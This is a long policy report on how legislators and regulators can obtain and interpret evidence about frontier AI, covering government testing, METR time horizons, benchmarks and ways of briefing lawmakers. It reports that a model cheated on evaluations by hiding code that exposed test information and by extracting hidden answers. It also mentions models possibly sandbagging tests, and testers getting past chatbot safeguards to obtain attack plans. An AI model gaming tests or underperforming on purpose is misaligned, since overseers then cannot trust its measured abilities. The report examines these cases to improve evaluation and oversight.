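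Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies are encouraged to set up their own evaluations or hire somebody to do them. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. His argument seems right for tests that involve secret information about weapons or cyberattacks. It is less persuasive for a question such as whether a company followed its own safety policy, which an evaluator can answer without a clearance.

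### Access that a company can't refuse

One way around the problem is to test products already on sale. In spring 2026 GAO, Congress's auditor, tested four popular chatbots without telling their developers. It reported in November that all four had provided information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, after the tester got past their safeguards. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* describes this as a departure from GAO's usual work of reviewing what the government does. GAO has little power to demand records from an AI company, but this test required only ordinary accounts that anyone can open.

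Reporters and state officials could run similar tests, with expert help to judge the results. They can't use this method to examine a model the company hasn't released, or to find out what the company knew about a weakness before the product went on sale.

The other way is to change the law. Executive Order 14409 states that its framework doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. On 10 November, Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would go further. A developer would have to give the NSA access to certain models before releasing them, along with information about their training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. In general, the developer could then release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

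If the government missed the deadline, however, the developer could go ahead. This protects companies from a slow bureaucracy, but it also means that the power would protect the public only if the government had enough skilled staff to finish reviews on time.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. The president could veto it, and Wiblin, who presents a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 House members in January, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks compulsory incident reports to Congress might attract that much support. He also thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights of American models,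 which would give it more access to them than the US government has.

### CAISSI's year

CAISI has a role in the White House framework, and it has had a difficult 2026. Its budget is $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of UK AISI's, although the leading AI companies are mostly American.

The centre has also kept losing its directors. One got the job in April and lost it within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, was director at the time of the May agreements and said then that independent and rigorous measurement was essential to understanding AI's effect on national security. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent body, has been acting director since.

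By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and Congress had started to ask why. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Developers have reason to support voluntary testing, because it can do them little harm and a good result from a respected tester is worth having. OpenAI may also think the tests are useful.

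The centre got its present name in the autumn. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that on 29 September President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" across the government; he prefers "super intelligence". A few days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

On 12 October The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays the report, adds that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, an informal reporting line.

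The two accounts differ on the details, and both rely on unnamed sources. But The Information spoke to current officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, while the Associated Press spoke to two former officials, so some such change is fairly likely to be under way.

Supporters of the change think it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. This argument is serious because a small office with an acting director may struggle to get senior officials to read about a dangerous flaw it has found in a model.

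Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, has a related complaint about the Super Intelligence Force. He thinks the administration increasingly treats the safety of AI models as a national security matter that requires secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

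There is no public evidence that anyone in the White House has changed a finding, but now that the reports have stopped, a change would probably go unnoticed. The Associated Press compares the centre with the government's road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. A carmaker or politician who disliked a published result would have trouble hiding it. If CAISSI published again, its place in the government would matter less, because outside experts could compare its findings with their own.

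Some work connected with the centre still comes out. On 28 October Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as Scale's first benchmark under a partnership with the centre. Other testers may find it useful, but it doesn't replace the centre's own reports on particular models. Congress may press harder for those reports once its committees change hands in January.

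## How can a non-specialist tell what a frontier model can do?

Officials who get to see test results still have to interpret them. They will mostly see benchmark scores, METR's time horizon, indices that combine many tests, simulated cyberattacks, trials with novices, and figures that AI companies collect about their own work. They can understand all of these without a technical background, but each can mislead.

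### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Testers give a model the problems and report the percentage it gets right. These tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, so companies publish a batch of scores with every new model.

Models soon get nearly everything right on a benchmark, so researchers have to replace it with a harder test that uses a different scale. A high score can also mean little in practice. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes a reading comprehension benchmark on which language models had overtaken people by 2018, when those models were still useless for most tasks. Scores can be too high because a model saw the questions during training. Companies choose which scores to put in their launch charts, so an official should ask for the ones they left out.

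### The time horizon, step by step

METR designed the time horizon to compare old and new models on one scale, measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person.

METR began with a collection of tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from trivial to very hard. The easiest took a person between one and 30 seconds. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the hardest, writing code that processes payments and avoids duplicates across time zones and currencies. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and human experts took 23 hours 37 minutes on average.

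METR then had people attempt the tasks, and used the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length. Where nobody succeeded, it estimated the length. Next it ran AI agents on the same tasks and recorded how often each agent succeeded. Finally, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a curve for each model relating its success rate to task length. The success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

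The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the 50 per cent horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, makes a good worked example. On METR's original tasks its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and only 25 minutes at 80 per cent, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Those two points give a value for b of about 0.8, which is enough to calculate the rest of the curve:

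| Time the task takes a skilled person | GPT-5's calculated chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

If a minister heard that GPT-5 "can do two-hour tasks" and gave it ten of them, about five would come back wrong. If she needed four out of five to be right, she would have to keep to tasks of about 25 minutes. The horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, and an agent may finish them much sooner.

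### How far to trust a horizon

Difficulty rises less evenly with task length than it does in the formula. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases as task length goes from about two minutes to 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

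Horizons are also imprecise, especially for the best models. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from five to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks a model can't do to find its limit, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest. METR had enlarged its collection of tasks in January, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new version as nearly saturated.

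The enlargement shifted the scores of models that hadn't changed. When METR (2026) recalculated them, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, to roughly three and a half hours, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. Someone who saw only those two doubling times, a few months apart, might well conclude that progress had just sped up.

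The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too, but this has not been tested.

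Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too tidy, since a computer can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. He also thinks that METR timed too few people and drew them from too narrow a group. He concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That seems right about the workforce, but the time horizon can still be useful for comparing models on software tasks.

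METR has since tested models on messier work. Its newest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An official who has to decide what to delegate would learn more from this contrast than from another record time horizon.

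### One model, three horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that would reveal information about the tests its work had to pass. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

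When a model cheats on a task, evaluators can count the attempt as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success, and the model's measured time horizon rises in that order. This scoring choice alone makes METR's highest figure at least 24 times its lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

The right figure depends on the question. An agency that wants to know whether the model can do a job as instructed should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about agents escaping from tests has reason to look at the cheating itself, because a model that can find hidden answers has shown some skill at getting around restrictions. Anyone who quotes only one of the three figures should say which one and why.

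### Combined indices

An index combines many benchmarks, so a developer can't make a model look good just by choosing a favourable one. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It uses one table of scores to estimate both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so readers can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

Indices can still disagree. In November 2026, as Zvi noted, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index but was three points behind on the company Artificial Analysis's index. That gap depended on how much effort the models put into an answer, which users can set. Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that Fable led only at its maximum setting, and that the top models tied at 62 at a lower, cheaper one.

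A point on an index also has no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of human work. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's in-house version of Epoch's index. Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index, so they aren't enough to show that progress has accelerated.

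### Cyber ranges and trials with novices

A cyber range is a simulated computer network, often modelled on a company's. An AI agent starts outside the network and has to reach a target inside, which may mean stealing a password on one machine and using it to get into the next. Testers count how many steps the agent completes, or how often it reaches the target. This is closer to a real attack than a test of one skill is, and a legislator can easily picture it.

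Testing a model's hacking skills on a simulated network can make the model look too dangerous if nobody defends the network, because a clumsy attack that a real security team would stop can then succeed. A test can also make a model look safer than it is. The AI Security Institute has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between different kinds of hacking, so a model that does poorly at one kind may still give serious help with another. Before relying on a result, an official should find out whether anyone defended the network and how much time and computing power the model had.

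A common worry about biological and chemical weapons is that AI will help amateurs do what only experts could do before. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning novices to use either an AI model or only a search engine. If the group with the model does much better, that is good evidence that the model helped.

The trials are hard to do well. The task can't be dangerous, so participants work on a harmless substitute, and the researchers have to argue that success at the substitute predicts success at the real task. The institute also mentions that researchers must choose how long participants get, how much they already know and whether they have a reason to try hard. Even if paid volunteers gain little from a model in an afternoon, a determined person with several months might gain much more. The trials are also slow, so the developer may have already replaced the model by the time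 a reassuring result comes out.

### What companies measure about themselves

Some of the most interesting figures come from inside AI companies, where people use the newest models on real work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents' success rate was 79 per cent at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

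According to iXBT, OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. The figures understate the improvement if staff handed over harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned to pick tasks that suit agents.

If success falls smoothly with task length, as in METR's curve, these numbers put the 50 per cent horizon for OpenAI's own research at a little over two hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, a rival's model released months earlier, was 12 hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is far messier than benchmarks, and that forecasts based on benchmarks increasingly diverge from what companies see internally. OpenAI's data support his point about messiness. But success on the shorter tasks also doubled in seven months, which is some evidence against the view that progress is slow.

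Companies also report what share of their code AI writes. This figure counts only code, so it can overstate how much of the work AI does. A programmer who decides what to build, rejects two drafts and corrects the third might record nearly all of the result as written by AI. OpenAI's specialists told the company that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, however much the agents had helped to carry them out.

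### Checking a claim

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, offers a method that works for all of these kinds of evidence. The reader identifies exactly what somebody is claiming and what they tested, then checks whether the two match.

The guide separates things that testers can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from abstract qualities such as intelligence. A model's correct answers on an arithmetic test are good evidence that people can use it as a calculator. They are very weak evidence that the model is intelligent, because it takes a much longer argument to connect the test result to that claim.

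A heading from November 2026 shows how the method works on a harder case. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about METR's investigation of Anthropic, Rodriguez says, "AI is now building AI twice as fast." (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) An official who heard only this might take it to mean that AI systems build other AI systems by themselves, that they now do so twice as fast, and that AI caused the speedup.

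METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its main evidence included the company's own version of Epoch's index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's overall estimate was a speedup of about 2 times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

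The claim about speed also assumes that the index stands for ability in general, although it consists of tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the earlier period was normal. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own caution that the index might exaggerate the real improvement and that growth before October 2025 might have been unusually slow. METR adds that it might be underestimating the acceleration if AI takes over more of the research.

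The claim about the cause is harder to check. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't responsible, and estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and took out most of the evidence METR found most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists human researchers in building AI.

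In informal polls included in the same investigation, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

A careful aide could therefore write that Anthropic's models have probably improved about twice as fast on well-defined tasks since October 2025 as they did before, and that METR believes AI assistance is the main reason. That finding is still striking, and an official could defend it in a hearing.

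### Why evaluators should state their assumptions

An aide can do this kind of checking only if the evaluator explains how the test supports the conclusion. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers be required by law to publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests, and that outside experts review the justifications.

The main concern is with tests that find nothing alarming. A developer typically thinks of ways its model could cause harm, designs safer substitute tasks, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model fails, the developer infers that it can't do the dangerous tasks either. This follows only if the developer thought of all the relevant dangers, no model could do a dangerous task while failing its substitute, and the testers brought out the model's full ability, which they might not have done if the model did badly on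 purpose.

Tests meant to give early warning depend on even more assumptions. Developers look for weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop when they find these weaker abilities. Barnett and Thiergart point out that both kinds might appear at the same time, or so close together that nobody tests the model in between.

They think experts can justify some of these assumptions when the danger is a human misusing the model, because experts can study what such people are likely to try. They don't see how anyone could currently justify the assumptions for an AI system that causes harm by itself. They conclude that the law should stop development when the justifications are inadequate. That could amount to a ban on the most capable systems, at least for now, and many people who want better evidence would not accept a ban.

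A regulator could adopt the disclosure rule without the ban. If a developer had to write "we assume that a model which fails our ten laboratory questions can't help with laboratory work", a biologist could say whether that was reasonable. Developers might produce long standard lists that nobody reads, and some assumptions would have to stay secret because they point to weaknesses. Even so, an official could do much more with a short list of debatable assumptions than with a sentence declaring the model safe.

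### Briefing an official when experts disagree

Experts disagree even more about the future than about current models. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, became famous in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes the best programmers at AI companies in 2027 and progress then speeds up dramatically. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gave much later dates. The median expert surveyed expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with a strong forecasting record) expected it in 2047.

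These dates refer to different events. One concerns programming at an AI company, while the institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could reach the first milestone many years before the second, so an aide who averaged 2027 and 2050 would not get a forecast of either. The two groups also disagree about substance, because the AI Futures Project expects automated programming to speed up everything that follows.

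The institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80 per cent. The experts' figures therefore imply roughly a 40 per cent chance (half of 80) of AGI by 2050, rather than the even chance an official might infer from "median 2050".

Predictions of AI progress have been both too fast and too slow, and an aide can report both kinds of error. In the summer of 2025, people commenting on tdo's thread noticed that AI progress was slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Scores on a well-known programming benchmark were around 75 per cent, while the scenario needed 85 by the end of August. A few months later, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR forecaster, found that predictions made in mid-January 2026 already looked much too conservative in February.

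A note for a minister might read: "Some forecasters expect AI to overtake the best programmers at AI companies within a few years, and think this could make AI improve much faster. A larger panel doubts that AI will outperform top professionals at all desk work before mid-century. Over the next year, we should watch whether agents get better at choosing research directions as well as at writing code. Hiring two more people who can read test results makes sense either way. Changing the school curriculum can wait." The last two sentences are the most useful, because they help the minister make decisions without having to know which forecast is right.

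### Questions to ask about any claim

An official who has ten minutes with a company, a testing institute or an expert witness could ask:

1. **Which model did you test, and how did you set it up?** The answer should cover the effort setting, the tools the model had, and whether the safeguards were on. A result for an unreleased model may not apply to the one on sale.
2. **What did the model actually have to do?** Ask to see one task it passed and one it failed. If the witness can't produce either, the claim probably comes from a press release.
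3. **How often did it succeed, and compared with whom?** Sixty per cent may be impressive if experts manage 50, and poor if a search engine is enough to reach 58.
4. **What counted as success, and when did you decide that?** Ask how the testers treated cheating and partial answers, and whether they fixed the threshold for concern before they saw the results.
5. **What else has to be true for this to matter outside the test?** This question brings out the assumptions, and it works equally well on people who think the model is dangerous and people who think it is safe.
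6. **Who paid for the test, and who could change the report?** METR gets most of its money from private philanthropy but receives free computing credits from AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, as they did METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR discloses this at the top of both.

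## Which ways of informing legislators and regulators work?

Officials who question a company about its test results need to know enough to understand the answers. Campaigners, universities and AI companies offer to teach them through private briefings, demonstrations, crisis exercises and fellowships, and some legislatures have a permanent office of experts. These methods are hard to compare because their organisers define success differently.

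A briefing can get an official's attention, win her agreement or improve her understanding, and people often confuse the three. An official who has seen a frightening demonstration may think about AI every day and still be wrong about what it can do. Another may sign a campaign's statement because she trusts the famous scientists who support it. A third may come to understand AI well and decide the briefer's proposals are a bad idea.

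### One-to-one briefings

ControlAI is an advocacy group that wants governments to license the development of the most powerful AI models and prohibit superintelligent ones. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, leticiagarcia (2025), one of its policy advisers, explains how the group approached British parliamentarians. The advisers wrote to parliamentarians they didn't know, kept writing until they got an answer, and usually went to meetings in pairs. Briefings took about 45 minutes and started with a 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and the heads of the biggest AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The advisers then said that engineers train AI systems rather than program them line by line, and explained why people might lose control of them. Finally, they asked the parliamentarian to support ControlAI's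 campaign publicly.

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 the adviser briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and one in three of them signed. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author followed the campaign up to 5 May 2026, by which time ControlAI reported more than 160 meetings and 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time advisers did this work. Each held a little over three meetings a month and presumably spent much of the remaining time trying to arrange them. Among politicians who hadn't supported the campaign before a meeting, 48.5 per cent signed.

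The House of Lords then held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the House of Commons had not considered it when the assessment appeared.

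The assessment is not independent, because its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also commented on the draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism. They compared the campaign with eight others and ranked it at or near the top for speed, but the ranking depends on which signatories are counted. Only about 46 were MPs, whereas the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. Many MPs had wanted that referendum long before the People's Pledge existed, though.

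As leticiagarcia points out, politicians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time, so a signature is better evidence of agreement than a compliment. But it doesn't show that the signatory understands AI, and some politicians signed without a briefing. The adviser's notes on what politicians got wrong may be more useful for judging understanding. Some politicians thought that an AI system misbehaves only if an engineer programmed it to, and one was sure that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous.

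### Live demonstrations

A demonstration lets officials watch a model do something or try it themselves. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety laws, held an exhibition in a House office building on 24 February 2025. Teams from 14 universities brought tools that faked people's voices, designed new viruses and misrepresented where drones were, according to the group's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025). Many congressional aides came, but the group named only one member of Congress, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Foster had backed a bill in 2022 to give Congress its own technology experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, so he probably needed less convincing than most. The group's director was confident the exhibition would help motivate Congress to pass legislation, but he offered no evidence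 of what anyone had learned.

On 22 April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee invited all House members to a closed briefing on "jailbroken" AI, meaning models without their safeguards. According to Battafarano's *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on "Jailbroken" AI Risks*, the demonstration was run by researchers and students from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. Members could type in their own questions. In a Politico report that the committee reprinted as *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026), committee chairman Andrew Garbarino says he asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and it answered in under three seconds.

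The briefing got members' attention. Andy Ogles, who chairs the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, said afterwards that Congress was "light years behind", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Members also learned that people can remove a model's safeguards and that models without them are easy to get. But the models' quick answers may have been wrong, and a search engine might have found the same information. Representative Gabe Evans told Politico that the models had answered a question about how to make a nuclear bomb, but he would have needed a physicist to judge whether the answer was correct.

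GAO's covert test of four chatbots in spring 2026 was better in this respect because, FedScoop reports, experts checked whether the resulting plans would work. But a frightened reader could miss the test's limits. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience in putting the plans together. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the test had too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to compare the products.

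RAND, an American research organisation that runs its own AI evaluations, advises people who design tests for policymakers to start with an ability that policymakers care about and can act on, for example through export controls (Wei, *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*). The designer then chooses a method, from multiple-choice questions, which are the cheapest and least realistic, to trials with human participants, which are the most expensive and most realistic. Finally, the designer should explain what the result means for a specific danger and what an official could do about it, since an official may spend one minute on the summary.

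The last piece of advice is the best, because a score without an explanation is almost useless to a legislator. The first is riskier. If every organiser picks the ability most likely to make officials act, officials will see AI models succeed at alarming tasks and hardly ever see them fail. RAND's own practice of testing many models on many benchmarks gives a fairer picture, although it is less engaging.

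### Exercises and everyday use

In a crisis exercise, officials act out their response to an imaginary emergency while an organiser gives them new information and tells them the consequences of their decisions. It takes a day of senior people's time, and someone has to write a realistic scenario. The Center for AI Policy ran one on AI threats to emergency services and said the discussions "should be a wake-up call" for officials, which is again a claim about attention.

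Exercises probably teach officials more about their own institutions than about AI. If the scenario has AI agents escaping from a company's test, the participants may discover that nobody knows whom to call at the company or which law lets them ask for its records. But the organiser decides what the imaginary AI can do, and if the organiser exaggerates its abilities, the participants will overestimate what real models can do.

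Using AI regularly is the easiest way to learn about it. Most of the parliamentarians whom leticiagarcia met had used chatbots only occasionally and for simple things, and one aide thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". More use would help, where the rules of the chamber allow it, but simple requests teach people little about what else AI can do. An aide could instead pick five tasks from her own work to which she knows the right answers, such as finding a mistake in a budget table, and give them to the newest model every few months. This would show her where models have improved and where they still fail, but not what unreleased models can do or how agents behave when they have weeks and a lot of computing power.

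### Technical fellows

A fellow is a technical expert who works in the office of a legislator or committee for about a year, usually paid by an outside organisation. TechCongress, a nonprofit, has placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress since 2015, including 15 in January 2026. Its *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs* lists a stipend of $96,720 a year for experienced fellows and the equivalent of $73,500 a year for early-career fellows. Even at the higher rate, stipends for 15 fellows would total only about $1.5 million a year.

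*TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr, 2018) evaluated the programme through interviews with ten fellows and seven of their supervisors. Seven of the fellows had worked on letters to agencies or companies and six on hearings, but only two on bills. Fellows were especially useful in private meetings with lobbyists and other visitors, because they could tell when a technical claim was nonsense. Several took on real responsibility within two months.

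Fellowships look like a good way to improve understanding because a fellow is present when a company makes its claim, whereas a briefing may have ended months before an official needs what it taught her. However, Shorr's evidence consists of interviews from before chatbots were popular, and he acknowledges that he wasn't looking for weaknesses. One fellow credited his success to being an activist rather than an engineer. Another worried about being overconfident outside his own field, which is a danger when an office treats its one technologist as an expert on everything.

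Congress also loses much of the knowledge when a fellow leaves. According to TechCongress' *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*, 30 of its first 123 fellows, about a quarter, became full-time congressional staff.

The Horizon Fellowship places experts in Congress and federal agencies. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that some critics complain fellowships like these too often have links to the technology industry. TechCongress tries to avoid the problem by taking no more than a fifth of its budget from any one funder, and it states that funders have no say in who becomes a fellow or where fellows work. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thinks fellowships do good but asks why Congress doesn't hire these people itself.

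### A permanent office

Congress used to have its own technology experts. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, partly because members felt they depended too much on the executive branch for technical advice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Representative Chuck Mosher, who complained that year that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts.

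Studies by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) began with a request from the head of a committee, which a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, decided whether to approve. OTA's staff then consulted outside experts, held workshops and put the draft through peer review. The finished study set out several policies Congress could choose from, as Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die* explains. This is a sensible way to improve legislators' understanding without asking for their agreement. OTA had about 200 people and produced some 750 reports and papers in 23 years. It cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money.

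In 1995 a new Republican majority that wanted to shrink the government stopped funding OTA. Critics argued that the office duplicated other bodies' work, was too slow for legislators and was sometimes biased. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written at the time, quotes Republican senators' suggestion that the Congressional Research Service could "probably" take over many of OTA's duties. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Office of Technology Assessment* says political symbolism was by far the main reason for the closure, and notes that several votes on saving the office were close.

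Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it. Instead it has built up a science and technology team at GAO, which had 49 people in 2019 and now has more than 100. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing".

Slowness, an old complaint about OTA, matters more for AI than it did for most of OTA's subjects. Germany, which kept its equivalent office, published a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out. That was quick for such a study, but a report on what the best models can do might be out of date six months later. An office could keep its longer studies for matters that change slowly, such as who should be liable for an AI agent's actions, and answer questions about current models separately.

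On 29 October 2026, Mark Takano, a California Democrat, and four other representatives introduced a bill that would let a revived office do both. The office would have 14 days to answer a question from any member or committee. According to MeriTalk, it would also have to balance its formal studies between the two parties' requests as far as practicable, and could borrow scientists from universities and companies for up to a year.

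The bill specifies no funding. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* reports that supporters most recently asked for $6 million, while Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation puts the cost of a modern OTA at nearly $100 million a year. With $6 million, the office would struggle to meet its deadline if even a tenth of Congress's 535 members sent it questions. Earlier versions of the bill failed in previous Congresses, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January.

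### How to measure understanding

Demonstrations evidently get attention, and ControlAI's briefings often win agreement. An organiser could test whether either improves officials' understanding by asking them to predict what a model can do and checking their predictions.

Suppose 60 legislative aides take part. The organiser picks 20 tasks, about half of which a current model can do, and each aide estimates how likely the model is to succeed at each one. The organiser then randomly assigns 30 aides to get the briefing this week and 30 to get it a month later. Just before the second group's briefing, all 60 make predictions about 20 new tasks. The briefers never see the tasks, so they can't teach the answers.

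Forecasters often use the Brier score for this. For each task, the organiser takes the probability that the aide gave, subtracts 1 if the model succeeded or 0 if it failed, and squares the result. The aide's score is the average over all the tasks, and lower is better. If the model can do exactly half the tasks, an aide might score as follows:

| Aide | Average forecast for tasks the model can do | Average forecast for tasks it can't do | Brier score |
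|---|---|---|---|
| Has no idea | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Is impressed by everything | 80% | 80% | 0.34 |
| Can tell the tasks apart | 70% | 30% | 0.09 |

(The scores assume that the aide gives every task in a column the same forecast.) A briefing that merely persuades aides either that AI is powerful or that it is overrated would make their scores worse.

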